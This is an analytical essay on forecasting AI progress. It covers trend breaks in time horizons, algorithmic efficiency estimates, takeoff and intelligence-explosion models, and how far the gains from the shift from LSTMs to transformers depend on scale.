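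Tests for breaks can also find ones that aren't there. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose research experiments, looks for a break using a common method called a Chow scan. The scan tries every release date with at least three models on each side, fits separate lines before and after, and places the break where two lines most outperform one. In *TasteVal*'s data, that was December 2025. But with many dates to try, random noise will often make one look like a break. When Ho, Denain and colleagues tried their own method on simulated data, it usually detected a doubling of pace within two to three months, but it also found an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that had none.

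Part of the bend in time horizons may come from the measuring scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. The leading models crossed that range between early 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of under four minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour. The fast growth in horizons during those years therefore exaggerates how much the models improved. But horizons kept growing quickly afterward, with Claude Opus 4.5 reaching 320 minutes nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a doubling about every 113 days. ECI, which doesn't use task lengths, also bends. The choice of tasks also affects the measured growth rate. Switching to METR's enlarged task set by itself shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

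The frontier also combines companies with different histories. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued in November 2026 that the first bend came from OpenAI, whose models began improving roughly twice as fast and took over the frontier. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. That second bend might be the same advance reaching Anthropic later.

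METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) favors a different cause. According to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3, and AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, showed that the published data also fit a jump at Anthropic's Mythos model followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. Allowing for a jump therefore accounts for a good part of the apparent change in slope.

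Forecasters mostly made modest adjustments for the 2024 bend. Ryan Greenblatt had thought larger RL runs might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) reported progress about 50 percent faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, calculated that the long-run trend led to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and raised her median to 24 hours in case the recent pace was faster. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called this much too conservative after Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour result (confidence interval 5 to 66 hours). The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original median, although the new tasks make a direct comparison unreliable.

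Thomas Kwa, lead author of METR's original time-horizon paper, left time horizons out of his own forecast. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, he notes that the AI Futures Model's date for automated coding can move from 2028 to 2049 depending on how strongly the time-horizon trend curves upward. He instead assumes that efficiency initially grows fivefold a year. He thinks progress would stall only if growth in compute and research staff slowed, there were no architectural breakthroughs, and nothing else was worth scaling up.

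### Tying the trend to compute

The November 2025 paper by Whitfill and colleagues asks what happens to the time-horizon trend if compute grows more slowly. To answer this, they separate the contribution of algorithms again. The horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithmic efficiency A improves according to

growth rate of A = constant × E^λ / A^β

where E is the compute that developers spend on experiments. The positive exponent β makes each further improvement harder to find. If E grows steadily, A settles into growing at λ/β times the rate of E. If training compute and experimental compute also grow together, the growth rate of the horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, and halving one halves the other.

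Whitfill and his coauthors applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, it arrives seven years later than under the simple trend.

They infer the rate of algorithmic progress from what compute leaves unexplained:

growth of A = (growth of horizon ÷ 0.45) − growth of training compute

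Algorithmic efficiency is estimated to improve about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 2-fold to 37-fold. If training compute grows fourfold a year, algorithms account for a little under half the growth in effective compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a similar share for time horizons, with algorithms accounting for 46 percent of their growth.

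In this model, new algorithms come only from experimental compute, and researchers, whether human or AI, have no separate effect. That assumption is reasonable if a shortage of chips limits research. It also rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI researchers speed up their own improvement without more chips. Adding human researchers to the model changes its results little, since halving compute growth would then slow the horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50.

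The equation also leaves out luck. If a new architecture multiplied A by 100, the larger A would make further improvements harder, and progress would slow until A returned to the path set by experimental compute. The breakthrough would bring forward about three and a half years of ordinary progress, like the outlier in the table. Someone who expects a new architecture to open up many further improvements would instead expect a lasting jump above the trend or a steeper trend.

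The 2026 data are hard to reconcile with strict proportionality. For the doubling time to fall from 196 days to 110, compute growth would have had to rise from fourfold to about twelvefold a year. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. That finding covers only one company and leaves out experimental compute. However, the derivation also assumed that horizons grow at a constant rate, and they have not. If AI systems are doing enough research to speed up progress, as METR concluded, the equation for A needs a term for their work.

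## Takeoff models, where research effort produces algorithmic progress

Unlike trend forecasts, takeoff models include the feedback from AI systems that do research on AI. Modelers disagree about whether this loop would speed up or die away, but most treat a new architecture as ordinary research output, which arrives gradually.

### The research production equation

Most of these models share an equation from the economics of innovation:

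dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here dA/dt is the speed at which algorithmic efficiency A rises, E is research effort, and c is a constant that converts effort into progress. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, but if it is below 1, the speed less than doubles because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as A rises.

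Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = c · E^λ / A^β

Whitfill and colleagues used this form with experimental compute as E. The ratio λ/β is the returns parameter r.

Under full automation, E depends on A. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. E is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of A = constant · A^(λ−β)

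If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and every improvement makes the next one come sooner. If r is below 1, the growing difficulty of finding ideas outweighs the growth of the AI workforce, and progress slows.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) work through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and the exponent λ−β is 0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace. Growth becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, and nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take five weeks.

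According to *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), these doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into 19 months. Chan and colleagues take this prediction of infinite progress as a sign that the equation stops working before the 19 months are over.

The λ of 1.40 in this example is odd. In the original economic theory, λ is at most 1 because researchers get in each other's way, but 1.40 would mean that doubling the workforce more than doubles its output. Even if r is right, the size of λ matters, because r determines only whether progress accelerates, and λ−β determines how sharply. Setting λ to 0.70 and β to 0.505 leaves r the same, but growth then takes 32 months to become ten times as fast.

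The equation has no term for a breakthrough, but the effect of one is easy to calculate. Suppose a new architecture multiplies A by 100 overnight, with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01. If people do all the research, E stays the same while further ideas become much harder to find, so the growth rate falls to about a hundredth of what it was. Efficiency would then only double over the next two and a half years. Without the breakthrough, it would have risen about a hundredfold in that time, so the lead from the breakthrough shrinks from a factor of 100 to a factor of two.

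Under full automation, the same breakthrough also makes the AI workforce a hundred times larger, which more than offsets the increased difficulty of finding new ideas. The growth rate rises sixfold, and the time until the equation breaks down falls from 19 months to about three. In this equation, the timing of a breakthrough relative to automation therefore matters as much as its size.

Both results assume that a breakthrough uses up easy ideas just as a hundredfold gain from ordinary research would. A new architecture might instead make new easy improvements available. A modeler could represent that by raising c or lowering β when the architecture arrives, but both are constants in the standard equation.

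### What the estimates of r rest on

The values of λ and β in the example are averages of estimates from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They used the number of published papers to measure research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and compared its growth with that of algorithmic efficiency. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The narrowest of the three 90 percent intervals runs from 0.727 to 2.094, so it includes values at which the loop dies away and values at which it accelerates sharply. Only the interval for language models, 1.069 to 3.212, lies entirely above 1.

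Counting papers within one field misses ideas that come from another. For example, transformers commonly use residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and this idea owes a lot to computer vision research that a count of language papers leaves out. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of efficiency growth for each field, so they had to assume that progress was constant. If much of the gain came from one architecture, the estimate of r would attribute it to the steady growth in papers.

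The transformer also complicates estimates of r, because its advantage over older designs is much greater in large training runs than in small ones, and training runs grew enormously during the period the data cover. Chan and colleagues point out that an estimate of r may therefore count gains from more compute as gains from research. With a fixed supply of chips, as in a takeoff driven by software alone, r would be lower than the historical figure.

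Experiments need chips as well as researchers, so Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate that includes compute. They used data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025, when its compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while algorithmic efficiency in the field grew about threefold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, based on its share of research spending. These figures imply an r of about 0.96. If AI labor then multiplies while the supply of chips stays fixed, r falls by a factor of three, because labor has only a third of the weight. That reduction also puts the central estimates from papers below 1.

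This calculation assumes that extra labor can partly make up for missing compute. Chan and colleagues write that if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible. They consider the evidence mixed, since researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments to large ones. Small experiments would be less useful for finding a design like the transformer, whose advantage shows mostly at scale.

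There are also reasons to think r is higher. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better tools and further training. And if one brilliant researcher can achieve more than any number of mediocre ones, smarter AI adds more to research effort than a head count shows.

### What a wide range for r does to a forecast

Modelers usually handle this uncertainty by drawing r, or the numbers used to calculate it, from a range. The table uses the interval from 0.727 to 2.094, with β fixed at 1.01 and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months. The table also assumes full automation and no shortage of chips.

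| r | Each doubling takes, compared with the one before | Second doubling | Thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.727 | 121% | 5.4 months | 10.3 years |
| 1 | 100% | 4.5 months | 3.8 years |
| 1.386 | 76% | 3.4 months | 1.5 years |
| 2.094 | 46% | 2.1 months | 0.7 years |

Across the interval for r, the date varies by almost ten years, but every row describes a smooth curve. r stays fixed throughout each simulation, as the multiplier does in Epoch AI's 2023 model, so a wider interval would add faster and slower curves but no sudden leaps.

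The difference affects how much warning observers would have of a takeoff. If the uncertainty is all about r, they can learn a lot about r from the second doubling, which takes two months in the fastest case and more than five in the slowest. They would have no such warning of a breakthrough that arrives at random. A modeler who widens the range for r to allow for new architectures may get a reasonable spread of dates, but will overestimate the warning time. Li and colleagues instead model improvements as arriving at random times.

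There is also a limit to how far A can rise. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* holds compute constant and allows for 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of further efficiency gains after AI takes over the research. At r = 1.386, the equation gives about 19 months for a gain of 6 orders of magnitude and only days more for a gain of 16. The limit therefore affects how far an explosion goes more than when it happens. A new architecture might raise the limit, so a modeler who draws the limit once per simulation has to include that possibility in the draw.

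### Davidson's 2023 model and GATE

In practice, AI will take over research gradually. Tom Davidson's model for Open Philanthropy links the share of tasks that AI can do to the effective compute of the largest training run. His best guess is that a run equivalent to 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms produces AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and that a run equivalent to 10³⁶ FLOP produces AI that can do all of them. Takeoff lasts as long as developers take to increase effective compute by these four orders of magnitude.

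Davidson had little evidence for the size of the gap. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and he guessed that two more steps of that size might be enough to cross the gap, which suggested a gap of about five orders of magnitude. Comparing brain size with intelligence in humans and other animals suggested about two. He settled on four and considered anything from one to eight plausible.

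AI speeds up takeoff by doing research. Once it can do half of the research tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, so total research effort at least doubles. The tasks that still need people and the compute available for experiments limit any further gain. In the simulations, automation makes takeoff about 2.5 times as fast. The median doubling time for algorithmic efficiency is 2.4 years when full automation is five years away and 0.2 years when it is one year away. On a chart of efficiency alone, this acceleration might look like a breakthrough, but it comes entirely from AI speeding up the research that improves AI.

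Davidson assumes that AGI comes from scaling up current approaches and not from new paradigms, so his simulations exclude the 6 percent chance he gives to a substantial discontinuity. The median simulated takeoff lasts 2.9 years, and the 10th and 90th percentiles are 0.8 and 12.5 years. Even without jumps, roughly 15 percent of simulated takeoffs last less than a year, mostly because the gap is small or because AI is already doing much of the research when the crossing begins. Davidson's own distribution, which allows for jumps and practical delays, puts the chance of such a takeoff at about 25 percent, but that figure doesn't show how much of the chance comes from breakthroughs.

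Davidson also considered a more direct argument for jumps, which Scott Alexander discusses in Astral Codex Ten. If evolution had selected animals for speed alone, it would have produced cheetahs and falcons, and then, by some accident, humans, who went on to build rockets. By analogy, a new AI technique might improve capabilities by orders of magnitude within months. Davidson thought such evidence was two to three times as likely if such techniques were possible than if they were not, but he gave it little weight because it is a single, hypothetical example.

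Davidson mentioned that one could read the argument as evidence for an extremely narrow gap. Alexander replied that a new paradigm might need less compute and could come at any time, whatever the size of the largest training run. He has a point, because a new paradigm could come without the warning people would get even with a narrow gap. In a simulation with a narrow gap, developers first have to build AI that can do a fifth of all cognitive work, and people would see it doing that work before AI did the rest.

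Epoch AI later built a similar model called GATE. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), GATE also uses Cotra's method to estimate the training requirement, divides research into tasks, and converts research effort into software efficiency. At its median settings, GATE predicts AGI in 2034. It also models how AI changes the wider economy and how those changes in turn affect AI development. GATE would represent a new architecture as a gain in software efficiency, as Davidson's model does.

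### The AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project's own model starts from METR's time horizons instead of the brain. Its first stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace all the programmers on a leading AI project. The forecasters extend the time-horizon trend to the length of task they think such an AI could handle, then adjust for slower growth in chips and staff, and for the help AI already gives researchers.

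The next stage depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. It ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes human researchers obsolete. In the last stage, the AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. In every stage, a shortage of compute for experiments limits what faster coding can achieve, so most of any intelligence explosion has to come from better research taste.

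With AI Futures Project's median settings, better taste alone does not sustain an explosion, because each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20 percent longer than the last. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, each doubling took 24 percent less time. The doublings are of different quantities, but the two central cases also differ on whether progress accelerates at all. Successive doublings get faster in 38 percent of AI Futures Project's simulations. In the full model, growth in the supply of chips and some further gains from coding also speed up progress.

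The simulations draw most of their inputs from distributions, including how fast time horizons grow, how far labor can replace compute, and how fast taste improves. Some inputs are correlated, so simulations with early automated coding also tend to have faster takeoffs. Compute and human staffing follow projected paths. Data supports only some of the settings, and the forecasters describe the rest as intuitive guesses.

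None of the inputs represents the yearly chance of a new paradigm. While discussing how to extend the time-horizon trend, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, asked whether to model new paradigms as a percentage chance per year of changing the trend's slope, but he left the question open.

Kokotajlo thought it plausible that current AI is limited in its ability to learn continuously on the job and to learn from little data. He was not sure that automating research required solving either problem. He thought very large versions of current systems might be enough, and that paradigm shifts would soon follow once those systems had sped up research. This is the best argument for leaving breakthroughs out of a forecast of automation, but it does not justify leaving them out of a forecast of takeoff, because they would arrive just when progress was fastest.

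He also questioned the link between early AGI and fast takeoff. If AGI comes late, developers will have far more chips, and the first method that works may be very inefficient. Takeoff could then be extremely fast, because developers could make the method much more efficient and run it on all those chips. A new architecture that arrived after a long stall would fit this scenario.

The forecasters used their judgment to adjust the results. Eli Lifland moved his median date from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of possible mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He raised the chance that superintelligence would follow automated coding within a year, from 26 to 30 percent, and within three years, from 43 to 60 percent. His main reasons were the automation of chip production and the wider economy, and the chance that AI would turn to research that needs fewer experiments. Kokotajlo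 kept his median and widened the distribution on both sides. He gave a 9 percent chance of very rapid change by the end of 2026 and a 6 percent chance of no AGI by 2050.

Kokotajlo also wanted to extrapolate more trends, especially the speedup that programmers get from AI. The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* includes that speedup, so the forecast depends less on one benchmark, but every trend it uses measures the results of past methods.

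### METR's simpler model

Thomas Kwa's February 2026 model for METR keeps the main parts of the AI Futures Model but has 8 parameters instead of 33. Its central equation is

dA/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · A^(1−β)

L is human labor, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks that remain, so if AI does half the tasks, L/(1 − f) is twice L. The exponents α and ζ set how much labor and compute contribute. As effective compute grows, f rises along an S-curve toward 100 percent but never reaches it.

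Kwa drew each parameter independently from a range, such as 25 to 50 percent for the share of tasks that AI could do in January 2026 and 0.3 to 1 for β. Until 2029, human labor doubles and compute grows 2.6-fold each year, and then both slow down. The median simulation reaches 99 percent automation of AI research in about 2032.

Kwa then fixed one parameter at a time and let the others vary. Two parameters had large effects. Setting β at 0.9, so that ideas quickly become harder to find, moved the median to 2034. The second parameter was the efficiency gain needed to raise automation from 50 to 73 percent, which Kwa let range from about 4.5-fold to 67-fold. Only values above 37-fold delayed the median to 2036. Labor's share of the contribution made little difference, because labor and compute both grow quickly.

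The sensitivity analysis varies the speed of smooth progress but doesn't include a sudden gain, whose effect can be roughly calculated from the equations. If AI could do half of all research tasks and a new architecture then made algorithms a hundred times more efficient, the S-curve would immediately raise that share to between 75 and 96 percent, depending on the value of the parameter to which the model is so sensitive. At the upper end, a single step would produce nearly all the automation that takes several years in the median simulation.

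With the other parameters at the middle of their ranges, efficiency would then go from growing fivefold a year to growing about 10 percent a year, because the greater difficulty of finding ideas would outweigh the extra labor. This happens because the model keeps human work as a bottleneck until automation is nearly complete. Kwa chose that assumption to be conservative, and it is conservative for smooth progress, but it also determines the outcome of a breakthrough by making the leap a one-time gain.

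### How long each step takes

All these equations let improvements feed back into research immediately. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) argues that the delay in this feedback matters more than modelers have assumed. An AI has to design its successor, and someone has to train that successor, before it can do any research. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time.

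Suppose A starts at 1 and each generation adds A² to it. Over four generations, or a year if each takes three months, A grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806. The corresponding smooth equation, dA/dt = A² with time measured in generations, reaches infinity after one generation, or three months. Ord proves that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the length of a generation shrinks toward zero quickly enough. Otherwise growth can still be faster than exponential, but A remains finite at any finite time.

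In the worked example from Chan and colleagues, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, while a large training run can take three months or more. Developers could partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model, but that is less promising for a new architecture, which usually requires training a model from scratch. If the time between generations can't shrink, faster progress has to come as larger gains per generation. People outside the company would then see a series of jumps even if the underlying research had advanced steadily.

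Another extension, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026), adds a second loop through hardware by considering software and chip research together. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, automating both fast enough could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate. Acceleration then depends less on r for software alone. It also depends less on a new architecture, since better chips could keep research growing after software ideas ran short.

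Davidson and his coauthors use A for computational efficiency, the amount of research that AI can do with a given set of chips. Ord points out that this describes an explosion of labor, with more and more copies of equally capable researchers, and that nobody has properly modeled an explosion of intelligence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, the research output per unit of compute on those tasks. A model with a single measure of progress implausibly implies that enough first-year computer science students would eventually do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

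In 80 percent of that paper's simulations, efficiency has lower returns than capability, so efficiency is the more likely bottleneck. A new architecture could affect either one. A design that runs the same AI researchers at a hundredth of the cost would relieve the bottleneck directly. A design that can do research tasks no earlier system could do would raise capability, and its value would depend on how many of the remaining tasks it took over. In the equation dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · E^λ, both designs count as increases in A, and the modeler has to decide how large an increase each one is worth.

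## Whether a new architecture can be measured in effective compute

A new architecture is easy to represent in A if it saves the same share of compute at every scale. If its advantage grows with the size of the training run, A has no single value. The transformer's advantage seems to grow this way, which is a problem for forecasters because the transformer is their usual example of a breakthrough.

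### When one multiplier is enough

Developers follow a language model's training by its loss, the average error in its predictions of the next piece of text. Some loss always remains, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Above that floor, loss tends to fall as a power of training compute C:

loss above the floor = k × C^(−p)

Here p is the scaling exponent and k is a coefficient. On logarithmic scales, the equation plots as a straight line with slope p and a height set by k. Two methods with the same exponent give parallel lines, and the constant horizontal distance between them is the compute-equivalent gain.

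*Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) compares a new design with a mixture-of-experts transformer, which uses only part of its network for each piece of text. The exponents fitted to the two designs agree to three digits, and the new design's gain stays between 1.13-fold and 1.29-fold across four scales, with no trend.

If the new method has a larger exponent q, the lines spread apart. Call the gain f(C), where C is the compute that the new method uses. The old method needs C × f(C) to reach the same loss, so

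k_old × (C × f(C))^(−p) = k_new × C^(−q)

and therefore

f(C) = (k_old / k_new)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

When q equals p, the last factor is 1 and the gain is constant, but when q is larger than p, the gain grows with compute.

Suppose the old exponent p is 0.05, the new exponent q is 0.075, and the two methods perform equally well at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Then q/p − 1 is 0.5, so the gain grows with the square root of compute.

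| Compute with the new method | Compute the old method needs | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1 |
| 10²⁰ | 10²¹ | 10 |
| 10²² | 10²⁴ | 100 |
| 10²⁴ | 10²⁷ | 1,000 |

A laboratory that tried the new method only at 10¹⁸ FLOP would see no benefit and might well drop it. The table also shows that "the gain at 10²⁴ FLOP" is ambiguous, because the gain is 1,000 if the new method uses that much compute but 100 if the old one does.

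Researchers disagree about how often architecture changes the exponent. Liu and Gore argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) that the exponents in current language models come from very general features, such as softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. If so, changing the details of the architecture or the data would change only k. They predict that loss above the floor falls as the one-sixth power of compute, which fits published results from two families of models. They leave open the possibility that a different kind of network could have better exponents.

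Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, found that smaller changes can be enough to make compute savings grow with scale. They tuned each design separately and made some networks deeper partway through training. A standard transformer needed 1.55 times as much compute as their best design at 10²⁰ FLOP and 1.8 times as much at 1.2 × 10²¹. They project 2.7 times as much at 10²⁵. A model trained with eight times the compute of their largest fitted run matched the predicted curve, which is a better test than most such claims get. Still, the projected gain grows slowly, by a factor of about 1.7 over five orders of magnitude of compute.

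### The switch from LSTMs to transformers

Ho and colleagues fitted a smooth trend to language models. Extending it from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000-fold, but they call this extrapolation naive and observed no gain that large in their data. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the innovations that could account for the extrapolated gain.

They began with ablations, experiments that swap out one component at a time. Starting from a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, they measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Normalization keeps the numbers inside a network at a steady scale. Applying it before each layer's main computation instead of after gave a 1.87-fold gain. A better optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters) gave a 1.67-fold gain, and a newer way of encoding word positions gave 1.44-fold. The choice of learning-rate schedule made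 a difference of less than 5 percent.

Multiplied together with the gain from replacing the LSTM, these gains come to 21.7-fold, but the measured total was 7.9-fold. Testing parts one at a time exaggerates what each contributed. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in a Model T. Even after adding generous published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of splitting text into pieces, they reached only about 76-fold at small scale, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

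They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for an early transformer rebuilt with components from around 2017, and 0.093 for a modern transformer. Most of the increase in the exponent therefore came with the switch to the transformer, and very little from later refinements.

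The gap grew within the experiments. To reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer, and to reach 2.5 it needed 29 times as much. With the early transformer's exponent, the gain over an LSTM grows with compute as C^0.33. That is about 44-fold over five orders of magnitude of compute, compared with 1.7-fold for the design that Chen and colleagues tested.

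Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute they associate with a notable model of 2023.

| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and training data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

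The second row is a correction to earlier advice on how to spend training compute. In 2020, researchers recommended spending most extra compute on larger models, but a 2022 paper showed that the amount of training text should grow as fast as model size. Following the 2020 advice also wasted more compute as training runs grew.

The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain from the smooth trend. Better data and many small innovations could each account for part of the gap. The trend itself may also be too steep. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that Ho and colleagues' method assumes all laboratories have equally good software at any given date. Parker Whitfill, an economist who works on these estimates, has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

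Ho and colleagues had estimated the transformer's gain at only 7.2-fold, with a 95 percent interval of 3.3 to 46. Much of the difference from 352 probably comes from their assumption that the transformer reduces loss by the same proportion at every scale, on top of a general improvement over time. If the transformer's lead kept growing as training runs grew, their model would include that growth in the general improvement. They also tried versions in which the exponents could vary, and these predicted held-out results almost as well, so they could not determine from their data which explanation was right.

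### How far to trust the 352-fold figure

The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figure for 2023 relies on extending the curve by about five orders of magnitude. Over that distance, small errors in the slope produce large errors in the estimate. Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the exponents 25 percent larger or smaller while holding the curves in place at 10¹⁶ FLOP, where they had data. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Their abstract for a 2026 conference had reported a total of 6,930-fold, about twice the revised figure.

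Exponents also depend on the data and on how the model splits up text. The modern transformer's exponent of 0.093 agrees with one earlier study, but the 2022 paper on balancing model size and data found 0.154, a difference more than twice the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents. Exponents are mainly comparable within a single setup, so a forecaster can't divide one paper's exponent by another's.

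Another objection is that the LSTM may have been trained poorly, because developers spent years learning how to scale transformers and almost nobody did the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each design and found that one layer worked better than two, but they accept that a thorough hyperparameter search at every size might have improved the LSTM's slope. They also left out later variants of the LSTM.

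*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compares one of those variants, a modern descendant of the LSTM called the xLSTM, with a standard transformer in 672 training runs. The xLSTM reached lower loss for the same compute across almost five orders of magnitude, up to models with 7 billion parameters. So networks that read text in sequence can compete at scale. But the xLSTM trains in parallel and alternates its memory layers with the same kind of feedforward layers that transformers use, so its results are weak evidence that anyone could have matched the transformer in 2017 by tuning the LSTM of the day. They are better evidence that the 352-fold gain comes from a package of ideas, some of which work without attention.

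There could also be an error in the other direction. Gundlach and colleagues trained on passages of just 128 tokens, which may understate the transformer's advantage, since part of it comes from using long passages. The xLSTM runs mostly used passages of 8,192 tokens.

The gap's growth from 7.9-fold to 29-fold was measured and can largely be trusted, at least for that LSTM, but the 352-fold figure is an estimate that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Either way, a single constant multiplier describes this change of architecture poorly.

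### The choice of reference

If gains depend on scale, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older method a forecaster compares against. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, all built the same way and each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency grows 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but shows no growth relative to ordinary "dense" transformers, which use their whole network for every input, because they are always twice as efficient as those.

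Growth in training compute could produce nearly all of the 63 percent without any new ideas. Training compute for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, and 4.1^0.33 is 1.59, a gain of 59 percent. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which developers switch to transformers in 2018 and invent nothing afterward, but the transformer's lead over LSTMs grows tenfold by 2025 because training runs get bigger. A trend measured against LSTMs would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those years.

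The figure of zero is less certain than the 63 percent because it assumes that mixture-of-experts designs give a constant gain of two. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰, with both gains growing with compute. If either is right, the advantage of these models over dense transformers has been growing too. The example is still a reason to be careful with the method, but real progress since the first transformers was probably above zero.

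A forecaster who ignores the reference algorithm can mix units. In the invented example from the start, physical compute grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, algorithmic efficiency grows by 0.4, and the requirement is six orders of magnitude away with today's algorithms. Suppose the 0.4 comes from a trend measured against LSTMs. About half of it (0.6 × 0.33, or 0.2) is only the transformer's growing lead over LSTMs. Today's algorithms are already transformers, so that half doesn't bring the requirement any closer. Effective compute in today's units therefore grows by 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, and the capability takes seven and a half years instead of six.

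The mistake matters more if compute stops growing. The forecaster would expect the remaining progress to take 15 years at 0.4 a year, but it would take 30 at 0.2. Forethought's *Notes* make a similar comparison with real estimates, using an earlier version of the figures from Gundlach and colleagues. From 2017 to 2025, algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold when compute follows its historical growth, but only 155-fold when compute is fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The doubling time is about 7 months in the first case and about 13 in the second, and nearly all of the 155-fold gain again comes from the switch to the transformer.

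Suppose researchers find a design that starts out no better than the transformer, but whose advantage grows as fast as the transformer's did over the LSTM. As training runs grow, it adds 0.2 orders of magnitude a year and restores the six-year date. The trend would show steady progress and no jump. If researchers found the same design after compute had grown a great deal, most of its advantage would arrive at once. Forethought gives the example of an algorithm that offers a threefold gain today but would offer a hundredfold gain if discovered later. Large advances of this kind should also become easier to notice as compute grows, since even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale.

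This makes past rates a poor guide, since they could overstate or understate future progress. One reader commenting on *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a summary that the research group posted on the forum LessWrong, argued that if two changes produced about nine-tenths of the progress, nobody knows what a third would do. Another replied that every other software improvement had been small, so software alone would achieve little once compute stopped growing. Both arguments rest on the same two changes, which are too few to show which reader is right.

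### How much of the progress was data

Part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress may come from better training data instead of better algorithms. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren (2025) argued from experience that better data accounts for much of the progress that compute doesn't explain. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate better data from better use of the same data.

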